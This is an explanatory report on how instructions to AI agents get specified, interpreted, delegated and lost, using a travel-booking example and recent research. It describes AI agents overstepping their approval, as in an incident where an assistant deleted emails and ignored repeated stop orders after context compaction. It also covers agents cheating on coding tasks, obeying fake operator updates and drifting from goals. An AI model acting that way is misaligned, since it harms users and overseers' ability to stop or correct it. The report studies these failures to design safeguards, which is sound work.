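Late information about the goal did not help, probably because the agent had already built the wrong thing. According to the paper's abstract, any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but the constraint results contradict this. Some groups in the tool-use benchmark were also small, with as few as five combinations of model and task.

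These two studies suggest that an agent should confirm the goal immediately and ask about other details as they come up. In the travel example, it should confirm which trip to change before searching for flights, but it can't ask about a 12.40 a.m. landing until it finds that flight.

In a separate test of 300 sessions with incomplete instructions, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average and Claude halfway through, which is late for a question about the goal. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but that label is questionable because every task lacked information, even if some could be completed without it.

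Telling a model to ask clarifying questions may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompting alone made models either ask about every query or ask vague questions. They therefore use two rewards in training. One depends on whether the user's reply raises the probability that a second, fixed model assigns to the correct answer, and the other on whether the request was ambiguous. Trinh and colleagues also found that training helped a smaller model ask better questions and solve more tasks, and that the improvement carried over between programming and database work.

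Extra questions can also make the result worse. *Asking What Matters* (2026) points out that they waste the user's effort and fill the model's context with irrelevant or unusable answers. But earlier research reviewed in *AgentAbstain* (2026) found that agents tend to invent missing details instead of asking for them. *AgentAbstain* pairs each case where an agent should hold back with a similar one where it should act, so an agent can't do well by always asking.

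A company can't set its own threshold for asking from these results alone, because the threshold depends on how serious each mistake would be. Trinh and colleagues' score for asking, for example, gives every gap the same weight.

### How agency law reads an instruction

When an agent can't ask what its principal meant, it has to interpret its instructions, and courts have long judged whether human agents did this properly. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law on people who act for others. An agent's express authority is what the principal has stated. Its implied authority extends to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. An agent expressly authorized to rebook a trip would probably have implied authority to cancel the old ticket, but not to upgrade to business class.

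The agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants from the principal's words and conduct and from the situation. This can occasionally justify departing from the literal instruction, and sometimes the agent must ask for clarification. The agent's interpretation has to be reasonable, but it doesn't have to be correct. A human assistant who books the 12.40 a.m. flight for a traveller who has often taken late flights may have acted within their authority, even if the traveller is furious this time.

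Under a duty of loyalty, the agent may not exploit a gap or ambiguity in its instructions to benefit itself or a third party without the principal's consent. The principal therefore doesn't have to forbid every form of self-dealing, so it can give shorter instructions. If the instructions don't name an airline, for example, the agent may not choose one for the commission it pays.

Legal scholars disagree about how much of this applies to AI agents. Kolt argues that earlier scholars' comparison of software agents to typewriters and calculators, which don't interpret anything, is out of date. The law also requires an agent to tell the principal relevant facts that it knows or should know, but it is unclear what an AI system "knows". The duty of loyalty is hard to transfer too, and Kolt observes that translating it for AI agents is, on some level, the alignment problem itself. There is limited,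 though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, but the companies that build them have commercial interests that may conflict with the user's.

Enforcement is another difference. A human agent who misreads instructions can lose their job or be sued, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's mover avoids the vase partly because of such penalties. Kolt doubts that conventional incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on AI agents, which act very quickly and make decisions that people can't easily explain. A company can adopt the law's standard of reasonable interpretation as a rule for its agent, but the company needs other ways to make the agent follow that rule.

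### Giving models rules of interpretation

Courts also use rules of interpretation, such as keeping to a law's wording or giving weight to its purpose. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such rules make language models more consistent. The researchers adapted 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, then asked five open-source models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with them.

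For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. That is a low bar, since one dissenter among the five models was enough, but a company that used one of these models to judge its agent's actions would often get a different answer by switching to another.

All five models tended to read the principles broadly. If they read an agent's rules the same way, prohibitions would block too much and permissions would allow too much.

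He and colleagues then took the five principles that caused the most disagreement and told every model to use the same interpretive rule. They tried 12 rules, including a narrow reading of the text and a broad reading of its purpose. Disagreement was usually lower than with no interpretive rule, but the effect varied by principle. Many of the rules helped with the principle about minimising assumptions about the user, but few helped with the one about desiring only humanity's benefit.

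Rewriting the principles reduced disagreement further, at least among 12 versions of a single model that each followed a different interpretive rule. For example, one principle originally required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty, while the revision only required them not to promote or condone such acts. On a scale where 0 means complete agreement, disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven human reviewers saw no substantial change in meaning, but the revision removes the duty to oppose cruelty, so a response that describes torture neutrally would satisfy the new version but arguably not the old one.

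He et al. acknowledge that a more consistent rule may not match its author's intent. A travel policy could replace "arrive at a reasonable hour" with "land before 10 p.m.", and every model would classify the 12.40 a.m. flight as breaking the rule. But a program that compares only clock times would permit the flight, because 12.40 a.m. is earlier in the day than 10 p.m.

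## Keeping the specification current

A rule can match a traveller's wishes when the company approves it but permit bad bookings a month later. This drift has at least five causes.

### Five causes of drift

Sometimes the principal changes their mind. A traveller who used to accept any landing before 2 p.m. misses a meeting because of a delay, and from then on wants to arrive the evening before. Neither the rule nor the airline's data has changed, so software can't detect the new preference until the traveller mentions it or starts refusing flights.

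At other times, the wish stays the same but the facts change. If the vendor moves to an office across the city, the traveller still wants to be on time, but a 1.50 p.m. landing is now too late. A change in the facts can also make a rule too strict. A $200 cap that allowed most flights in spring may rule out nearly all of them in December.

The agent may also gain new tools. If the company connects it to the traveller's frequent-flyer account, the agent can spend 60,000 points on a flight without approaching the $200 cap, which counts only money. Such additions are easy to make. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software.

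The words in a specification can come to cover different things. Suppose an airline starts selling a basic fare with no cabin bag, and its booking system labels the seat "economy" like any other. The condition "same cabin" now covers a ticket that nobody had in mind when they approved the condition.

The original reason for a rule can get lost as people patch it. Suppose a company forbids connections shorter than 90 minutes because one employee uses a wheelchair and needs time to change planes. Someone later adds an exception for small airports, and someone else adds one for urgent trips. A third person sees a rule that is mostly exceptions and deletes it. Each edit is reasonable given the rule's text, which doesn't mention the employee who needs the extra time.

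When the principal changes their mind, the intended set I changes. New tools, new meanings of terms and patches change the permitted set S, and changes in the facts can alter either set.

### Why stricter rules can permit more

A company worried about drift might tighten all its rules. Armesto and Kolb prove that this shrinks the set of permitted actions, but only while the list of available actions stays the same.

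The delegation envelope D contains the actions that pass four tests. Suppose the company replaces each test with one at least as strict, so that any action that passes the new test also passes the old one. Every action in the new envelope D′ passes all four new tests, so it also passes the four old ones and was already in D. Therefore D′ ⊆ D.

The travel rule permitted seven of ten flights. Suppose the company lowers the cap from $200 to $150, which leaves five. It also connects the agent to a rail site with six trains, four of which satisfy every rule. The agent may now choose among nine bookings instead of seven, although no rule has become looser.

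The proof still holds for the original ten flights, since none of them can move from forbidden to permitted, so the company only has to review the trains. A simple safeguard is to block every new tool until someone has checked what the existing rules would let the agent do with it.

Armesto and Kolb also exclude other kinds of revision, such as adding a role or splitting a broad action into safer parts. For example, a company might replace the forbidden action "buy a ticket" with "buy a refundable ticket" and "buy a non-refundable ticket", then allow the first. This may be sensible, but it gives the agent a new permission.

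A stricter rule is only certain to prohibit everything the old one did if the facts stay the same. For example, an old rule might require a landing before the meeting, and the new one a landing at least an hour before it. If the vendor also moves the meeting from 3 p.m. to 6 p.m., the new rule permits a 4:30 p.m. landing that the old rule prohibited. Adding a condition can also loosen a rule. "Interns may not book flights abroad" prohibits less than "Interns may not book flights".

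### What a chain of delegation preserves

Agents often pass parts of a task to other agents, so a specification can also go wrong on its way to the agent that acts. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, require each delegation to cover no more than the one before it, a property called attenuation. If the first agent may spend $200, for example, it can't authorise a second one to spend $300. Some systems enforce this with signed tokens. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, the cryptography stops an agent further down the chain from expanding the permissions it received.

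This prevents authority from growing, but it compares each permission only with the previous one, not with what the traveller wanted. Two of the seven flights that the travel rule permitted were unacceptable. A signed permission to book only those two would be a valid narrowing, even though the traveller would want neither flight.

Narrowing permissions doesn't preserve the purpose of the task either. Permission to book "one night in Leeds, up to $150" leaves out that the traveller has to walk to the vendor's office in the morning. Ibrahim and Li let delegations carry conditions, such as an expiry after ten seconds, that are checked whenever an agent makes a request. This protects any condition written in checkable form, but the hotel agent receives "close enough to walk" only if an earlier agent included it.

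In the study of organisations, a subordinate's "zone of indifference" is the range of instructions they carry out without question. Tomašev and colleagues apply the term to AI agents. They argue that current agents comply with anything that doesn't trigger a safety filter or violate their system instructions, so a small misunderstanding can pass through a long chain of agents without any of them objecting. Surapani and colleagues add that a sub-agent may have its own hidden prompt, memory and credentials. Both papers explain how intent could get lost, but neither measures how often this happens.

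A calculation with assumed numbers shows how quickly small losses could add up. Suppose the traveller has six conditions: arrive before the meeting, stay in the same cabin, spend at most $200 more, avoid overnight flights, leave the return flight alone and book a hotel near the office. The task passes through four hand-offs. Assume that each condition survives each hand-off with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all six reach the last agent is:

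0.95^(6 × 4) = 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29

On average, about one of the six conditions is lost. The probability that all six survive is sensitive to the assumed survival rate of 0.95. It would be 0.79 with a rate of 0.99, and only 0.08 with a rate of 0.90. It also depends on conditions being lost independently, and if they always survived or disappeared together, that probability would be 0.95⁴, or 0.81.

The chain loses so many conditions because each agent works from the previous agent's version. If every agent received the traveller's original record and missed each condition with probability 0.05, the last agent would have all six with probability 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, however long the chain was.

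Forwarding everything that earlier agents did is riskier. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents that had to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits in a stock-trading simulation. In the 2025 work it builds on, agents under adversarial pressure drifted from their goal over long contexts. The newer agents resisted such pressure well, but when given the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too and did not return to the goal. A company that hands a half-finished task to a better model should therefore restate the goal, though the simulation is very different from travel booking.

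### Instructions that disappear during a task

An agent can lose an instruction even when it doesn't hand work to another agent. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task approaches that limit, the agent's software usually has a model summarise the work so far, then discards the original text and continues from the summary. This process is called compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction, that instruction no longer affects the agent.

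The safety researcher in Yan's account of the inbox deletion was Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, who was using the open-source assistant OpenClaw. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about it from 23 February 2026. She had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that during compaction "it lost my original instruction". The screenshots that Willison describes show her telling the agent to stop at 6.01, 6.02 and 6.03 p.m. while it kept executing commands. She had to run to the computer to stop it.

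The posts and screenshots are good evidence that the incident happened, but the explanation is Yue's own. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also relies on her account for the claim that the instruction was lost. It describes an attempt to delete emails, so it is unclear how many the agent deleted. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find before the incident, but didn't know whether she had missed one. Losing the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later orders to stop.

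Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with an open model and a simulated inbox. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction to wait, which makes Yue's explanation plausible. Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so even a visible instruction doesn't guarantee compliance.

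Estimates of how much instruction content is lost in compaction vary widely. Wang, Zhang and colleagues placed instructions at the start of long conversations and checked whether they survived compaction. They also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software projects. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 269 instructions from 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents.

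| Study | Type of instruction | Missing after compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Inserted by the researchers | 83% on average |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | From real software projects | At least 71% with every method |
| Salle and colleagues | What to build | 6% |
| Salle and colleagues | How to work | 36% |
| Salle and colleagues | What not to do or touch | 37% |

The figures from real sessions are probably a better guide to ordinary use. Wang, Zhang and colleagues mostly used smaller open models, and they made many of their test conversations by joining unrelated ones, so an instruction from the beginning had little relevance to the rest and was more likely to be left out of a summary. Length also matters, since about 90% of instructions survived in one of their settings when the conversation was a tenth as long.

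Salle and colleagues suggest that a summary mainly keeps what the agent needs to continue. A coding agent can also reread its files to see what it is building, but the files don't show what it must leave alone. In the travel request, a summary would probably keep "find a flight to Leeds" but might drop "don't touch the return flight".

Repeated compaction makes this worse. In another test, Salle and colleagues gave agents three rules against cheating on a programming task. On average, 0.9 of the three were missing from the first summary and 1.9 from the tenth, although the models had explicit instructions from the software to keep constraints. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 rules on average, while those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. The agents that cheated began doing so before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't have caused them to start.

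In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured the effect on behaviour more directly. Seven models received a rule, worked through a long series of harmless requests, and then received a request the rule forbade. None broke the rule while it was visible, but after compaction they did so in 30% of runs. In the runs where Chen checked the summaries, the agent never broke a rule that had survived in the summary, but it broke 38% of those that hadn't.

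Violations rose most for rules specific to an organisation, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms such as not revealing someone's social security number. Models often follow those norms without being told. Violations of a rule against purchases above $100 rose by 43 points. A company's travel limits are therefore more at risk than common-sense prohibitions. The overall violation rate depends on the length of the summaries, though, and Chen deliberately used very short ones. As the limit on their length fell from 300 words to 15, violations rose from 7% to 28%.

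A summary can also add steps the user didn't ask for. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to send a friend the film titles the friend had requested. The summary listed the next step as sending the film list, so the agent sent every title it had found. It couldn't distinguish the summary's plan from the user's instructions.

Models can stop following instructions even without compaction. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models formatting rules and then a long debugging task. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at the fifth turn but 33% at the sixteenth, while it always included a required incident number. Three of the four models with detailed data showed this gap between prohibitions and requirements, and Gemma 4 31B showed almost no violations.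 Gamage chose bullet points because software can detect them reliably, and it is unclear whether compliance with a ban on spending would decline in the same way.

The best-supported remedy is to store the rules separately and add them back after every compaction. This kept over 90% of instructions in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' tests. In Chen's main tests it reduced violations to zero, and in a separate check agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. The set-up in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task prompt after each compaction, which protects the first request but not instructions the user adds later. A policy engine avoids the problem for any rule it can check, because its rules are stored outside the model's context.

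A restored rule can still be out of date. If the stored rule gives the meeting time as 3 p.m. and the vendor has moved the meeting to noon, the software will repeat the wrong time after every compaction.

### Maintaining the rules

No single measure catches all five causes of drift.

| Measure | What it can catch | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Changes of mind or facts that nobody reported | Design argument |
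| Version numbers | New tools, and words whose official definition changes | Design argument, with existing systems for tools |
| Link from each rule to its reason | Patches that would defeat the reason, and reasons that no longer apply | Reasoning only |
| Review triggers | Changes in facts, tools or definitions that appear in the company's data | The tightening proof, for new tools |
| Revocation | A change of mind, once the principal acts on it | Design argument, and Yue's experience |
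| Replay of past cases | Unintended effects of a patch or a new definition | Related uses in research |

None of the support for these measures comes from an experiment that compared drift with and without them. The reason to adopt them is that most take little effort and each addresses a mechanism that clearly exists.

Expiry dates work best when they are tied to the task. If a company reviews a rule every 30 days and the facts change at a random moment, the rule will be out of date for 15 days on average before anyone looks at it. That delay may be fine for a fare cap but is too long for a rule about tomorrow's meeting, so permission to rebook one trip should end when that trip does. An expired prohibition lets the agent do more, so a prohibition's expiry date should prompt a review and leave the ban in force until someone decides whether to keep it.

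A version number lets the company record which definitions a person saw when they approved a rule. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system in which tool providers sign numbered definitions of their tools. If the definition changes, the company can suspend the approvals that relied on the old one. But this wouldn't catch the basic fare if the airline sold it under the existing "economy" label without changing the tool's definition.

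Linking rules to the reasons for them makes review triggers more precise. If the rebooking rules link to the vendor meeting in the traveller's calendar, moving or cancelling that meeting can flag all of them for review. A link from the 90-minute rule to the employee's needs would have warned the person who wanted to delete the rule, though for privacy the link might have to show only the word "accessibility" and the name of someone to ask. The company should also review the rules whenever the agent gains a tool or a role.

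### Taking permission back

Principals need to be able to revoke permissions through a channel that the agent can't ignore. Yue's messages had no effect, but if the email service had checked a revocable permission before each deletion, she could have used her phone to stop the deletions.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* distinguishes revoking an agent's mandate from shutting the agent down. A vendor may run the agent while its customer controls the mandate, so the customer can revoke the mandate but can't shut the agent down. Yue could do both only because the agent ran on her own computer.

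Changing a rule through the conversation is also unsafe because agents sometimes obey fake updates. In one of Chen's tests, a message that falsely claimed to be a policy update from the operator led agents to break a stored rule in 17% of runs. Telling the models that nothing in the conversation could override the rule reduced this only to 10%. Genuine updates should therefore arrive through a separate channel that can't be imitated in the conversation.

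Permissions already granted can also become outdated. Ibrahim and Li point out that the contents of an issued token don't change when circumstances do. Unless the receiving service checks whether the token is still valid, an agent could keep using it until it expires. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* adds that delayed actions can outlast their approval. If the agent has scheduled a purchase for midnight and the traveller withdraws permission at eleven, the system has to check again at midnight. A sub-agent may also keep following the old plan after its parent changes it.

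An agent may hold authority from several sources. The survey describes a design in which an agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. This way, one person can withdraw authorisation without disrupting everyone else's work. But a traveller who revokes a hotel agent's access might not realise that their employer has authorised the same agent separately. The system should show the traveller what authority remains.

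### Replaying past cases

Before changing a rule, the company can apply the old and new versions to past requests and list every decision that differs. Suppose it raises the cap to $250 to allow flights like the earlier one at $210. If the new version also permits three business-class bookings that the old one refused, the edit probably removed the cabin condition by accident.

The comparison needs no new judgement about the hundreds of cases where both versions agree. Researchers already replay tasks for related purposes. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system that uses replay to find actions that exceed the permissions a task needs, and Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs to test their Cedar rules.

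Past requests don't cover a tool that the agent gained yesterday, so the company has to invent test requests for it. Recorded answers can also be out of date. If the traveller now wants to arrive the evening before, a correct new rule will refuse flights that the traveller used to accept, and replay will report those refusals as mistakes. Dating each answer and noting the reason for it would help the reviewer tell an outdated answer from a faulty rule.

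### Learning from past approvals

A system could also update its rules automatically by learning from what the principal approves. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes research on predicting people's data-sharing preferences from context. It also describes a system that applies a user's lasting rules first and passes the remaining requests to an assistant that can consult the user.

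Rules learned from a principal's decisions are most likely to match the principal's intent when the same kind of request comes up often, the principal reads each one, and their preferences are fairly stable. A traveller who has refused 20 overnight flights and accepted none probably doesn't want the next one. An agent could learn a rule against overnight flights from those refusals, so the traveller wouldn't need to write one.

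If the participants in Yan's study approved actions outside their tasks without much thought, a system that learned from those approvals would wrongly treat them as standing permission.

Old approvals can also outweigh a change of mind. Suppose the system permits early-afternoon landings as long as most of the traveller's recorded answers about them are approvals. If the traveller changes their mind after 40 approvals, it would take 40 refusals to end the permission. Counting only the last nine answers reduces that to five refusals, but then five hurried approvals can create a permission.

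Neither method works if the system stops requesting approval. Once it has learned to permit these landings automatically, the traveller has no chance to refuse one, and the record stays at 40 approvals. The system needs to keep requesting approval for a small random share of the actions it would otherwise allow. It should also count later corrections, such as a traveller cancelling a flight the agent booked.

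An approval may also have depended on circumstances that the system didn't record. A manager who accepts a $210 increase because the meeting is urgent hasn't agreed to the same increase for every trip. Similarly, the agent's good behaviour in Yue's test inbox was weak evidence of what it would do with an inbox large enough to trigger compaction.

A learned restriction can take effect immediately, because the worst result is usually a refused booking or an unnecessary question. For safety, a learned permission should go to whoever owns the limit as a proposed rule, with examples of what it would allow, the reason for it and an expiry date.

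## How this compares with specifying values for AI systems

No entry in the travel record forbids the agent from inventing a bereavement to get the airline to waive its change fee. The traveller and the employer rely on the model's developer to have dealt with lying already. Dealing with lying is part of value specification, which means stating or learning the general goals and principles an AI system should act on in all its tasks.

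Developers have three main ways to specify values for an AI system. The first is to write a reward function, a formula that gives a number to each step or outcome. In reinforcement learning, the system then uses trial and error to find the behaviour that collects the most reward. An AI travel agent might lose one point for every $100 it spends and ten points for a missed meeting.

They can also have the system learn people's preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what people do, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) infers one from their ratings of a system's answers. Both commonly assume that people choose better options more often, with some noise. If U(c) is how much a person values option c, the probability of choosing it is:

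P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here ∝ means "proportional to", E is an average over uncertain outcomes, and β measures how reliably the person picks what they value. If two flights are worth 2 and 1, the person has a 73% chance of choosing the better one when β is 1, a 50% chance when β is 0, and a nearly 100% chance when β is very large. The system infers U from the choices it observes.

Finally, developers can write principles in plain language, in a document called a constitution or model specification. In one method, a model criticises its own answers against the principles and revises them, and the developer then trains it on the revisions.

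### What the system should follow

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could follow. The travel examples below are not from the paper.

| Target | The agent does what... | On the travel request | Gabriel's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the principal says | Moves the flight, even to one that lands after the meeting | Too literal |
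| Expressed intentions | the principal means | Finds a flight that arrives in time | People can intend foolish or harmful things |
| Revealed preferences | the principal's behaviour suggests | Books late, because the traveller always does | People make choices that harm them, and their behaviour reveals little about rare cases such as emergencies |
| Informed preferences | the principal would want if rational and informed | Avoids an airline whose strike the traveller hasn't heard about | An informed person can still want to harm someone |
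| Interests | is best for the principal | Suggests a video call so that the traveller can sleep | A person isn't entitled to everything that would benefit them |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Refuses to lie about a bereavement | People disagree about which values to use and who should choose them |

Gabriel favours moral principles that combine some direction from the principal with limits on what the principal can ask for. A travel mandate has a similar structure, since the traveller directs the agent within the employer's limits. But the employer's limits come from its authority over the trip and may be unfair. Armesto and Kolb point out that "authorized" in their framework means only that the policy in force allows the action, not that the policy is ethically justified.

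"Values" is the vaguest of the six targets. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition is hard to put into practice, and proposes to define values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely a means to something else. A traveller acts on a value if they take the earlier flight because being reliable matters to them, but not if they only want to avoid a queue. This definition gives researchers something to ask people about, although many travellers would struggle to say whether they were acting on a value.

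Gabriel also doubts that developers can perfect a training method first and load any values into it later. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, so it fits moral theories that maximise some good, such as happiness, more easily than theories built on rights that no amount of benefit can override. The training method restricts which values a developer can express, much as the fields of a typed mandate restrict what a traveller can ask for.

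### Some tasks have no reward function

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved a precise version of this restriction. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. They considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable ways of behaving, a ranking of ways of behaving, and a ranking of sequences of events. For each, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

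A travel example shows why. Suppose the traveller wants the same airline in both directions and doesn't care which. The agent books the outbound flight and then the return, choosing airline A or B each time, and its state records only which flight it is booking. Write r₁ for the reward on the outbound booking and r₂ for the reward on the return. Both acceptable plans must score higher than both unacceptable ones:

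- acceptable: r₁(A) + r₂(A) and r₁(B) + r₂(B)
- unacceptable: r₁(A) + r₂(B) and r₁(B) + r₂(A)

If each acceptable plan scored higher than each unacceptable one, the two acceptable plans would have a higher combined score than the two unacceptable ones. But both combined scores are sums of the same four numbers, so no choice of rewards works. Abel and colleagues' own example has the same pattern, and they give another in which a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, but any direction is acceptable.

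The problem disappears if the state also records the outbound airline, because a reward can then give a point for matching it. The theorem covers only rewards that can't refer to the past. The researchers also assumed a finite environment, fixed rewards and behaviour without randomness, and they ignored how a reward affects learning. Under these assumptions, they provide an efficient method that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. They tested it on randomly chosen tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Nearly every setting included some tasks that no such reward could express, so these tasks aren't just contrived exceptions. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), a later paper, notes that Abel and colleagues gave only counterexamples. It works out the exact conditions under which such rewards can express three classes of task,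 including multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks.

Unlike a reward function, a mandate can state "same airline both ways" directly. But a Cedar rule that evaluates one request at a time can't compare flights booked in separate requests, so it needs the same remedy as a reward function.

Abel and colleagues also proved that a reward may exist for a task in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them, so a designer may have to know where the system will operate. A company that uses one scoring formula for both domestic and foreign trips could run into this problem, even if it could adjust the formula to work well for each kind of trip.

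### Behaviour alone doesn't reveal preferences

A developer who can't write down the right reward can try to infer it from people's behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this requires assumptions about how rational people are. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

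Suppose a traveller always takes the first flight of the day. At least three explanations fit:

- The traveller wants to arrive early and plans well.
- The traveller would rather sleep, but an exaggerated fear of delays always wins.
- The traveller wants to arrive as late as possible and reliably does the opposite of what they want.

The third is absurd, but it predicts every booking as well as the others do. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help. An agent that acts on the wrong reward may do at least half as badly as the worst possible agent.

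We can't choose between explanations that fit equally well by the usual method of preferring the simplest, because reversing both the wants and the planner gives an explanation almost exactly as simple as the original. Some of the simplest explanations are also empty, such as one in which the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. It is only a conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than these. The argument for it is that a sensible explanation must include how strong each bias is and when it applies, but nobody has a formal definition of "sensible" to test it with.

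People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone.

The same difficulty affects a system that learns a traveller's rules from past approvals. When Yan's participants approved actions outside their assigned tasks, they may have been careless or may have found the actions useful, and the clicks would look the same either way. A written mandate can rule out some explanations. If a traveller writes "no flights before 8 a.m.", the agent can rule out a liking for early flights as the reason for their past early bookings. The agent still has to assume that the traveller was sincere and understood the question, but that is much safer than assuming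 that every past booking was a good one.

### Reading a written goal as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply similar reasoning to a written reward function. The system treats the reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, not as the goal, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In their example, an engineer designs a robot to reach a target, expecting only grass and dirt. The robot then meets lava, which the reward doesn't penalise because the engineer never thought of it.

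The method assumes that authors tend to write rewards that would lead to good behaviour in the situations they considered:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\*ᵀφ(ξ)])

Here w̃ is the written reward, w\* is the true goal and M̃ is the environment the author had in mind. w\*ᵀφ(ξ) is the true value of the behaviour ξ that the written reward would produce in that environment, and β measures how good the author is at writing rewards. The system then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each possible true goal is, given what the author wrote.

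Suppose an employer's booking system offers only refundable tickets. The employer has two flights in mind, a $300 flight with a change of planes and a $500 direct flight, and can tell the agent to prefer either "the cheapest" or "the fewest changes". The employer writes "the cheapest". Suppose also that every $100 counts as one point, β is 1, and three possible true goals were equally likely before the employer wrote the instruction. If the true goal is a low price, the $300 flight is worth two points more than the direct one, so the chance of the employer writing "the cheapest" is e²/(e² + e⁰), or 88%.

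| Possible true goal | Advantage of the $300 flight | Chance of writing "the cheapest" | Probability of this goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low price only | +2 | 88% | 47% |
| Low price, but a non-refundable ticket is as bad as paying $150 more | +2 | 88% | 47% |
| Fewest changes, worth two points | −2 | 12% | 6% |

The instruction is strong evidence against the third goal. It can't distinguish between the first two, because both favour the same flight when every ticket is refundable.

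The booking system later adds non-refundable tickets. The agent now has to choose between a $250 non-refundable ticket and a $350 refundable one, each with one change of planes. The next table compares them with the $300 flight the employer had in mind.

| Ticket | Price only | Price and refundability | Fewest changes | Weighted average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250, non-refundable | +0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.23 | −1 |
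| $350, refundable | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.47 | −0.5 |

An agent that follows the instruction literally buys the $250 ticket, as does one that plans for the average. An agent that avoids the worst case buys the refundable ticket. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the worst-case approach because planning for the average discards the uncertainty that the method identified. The agent's choice also depends on the baseline. If it compared the options with the $250 ticket instead, the refundable ticket's worst case would be a loss of one point, and the agent would choose the $250 ticket.

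In their simulations, this approach reliably kept the robot off the lava when the robot could identify terrain directly. It also helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings, but less so when a classifier had already labelled the lava as one of the familiar terrains. No people wrote the goals used in the tests, and the method can work only if something close to the true goal is among the candidates. It also requires knowing which alternatives the author was choosing among, an assumption that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states explicitly. An agent this cautious will also avoid good surprises, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the author to be important.

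For a travel mandate, the agent should ask, since one question about refundability is less trouble than either mistake. Each rule should be stored with the cases its author considered. If the record shows that every ticket was refundable when the employer wrote "the cheapest", the agent has a reason to ask when a nonrefundable ticket appears.

### Constitutions and model specifications

Written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, avoid putting a number on everything, but they bring back the problems of prose. In an experiment by He and colleagues that used the principles of Anthropic's constitution, five models often disagreed about whether an answer complied.

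In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions and gaps on a much larger scale. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models from four companies answered, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 by how strongly it favoured each value. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 of about 300,000 varied scenarios.

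The researchers tested whether disagreement points to faults in the written principles. They had Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 judge the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, which they describe as the only detailed specification public at the time. One of the five was o3, so it also judged its own answers. An answer failed if most judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

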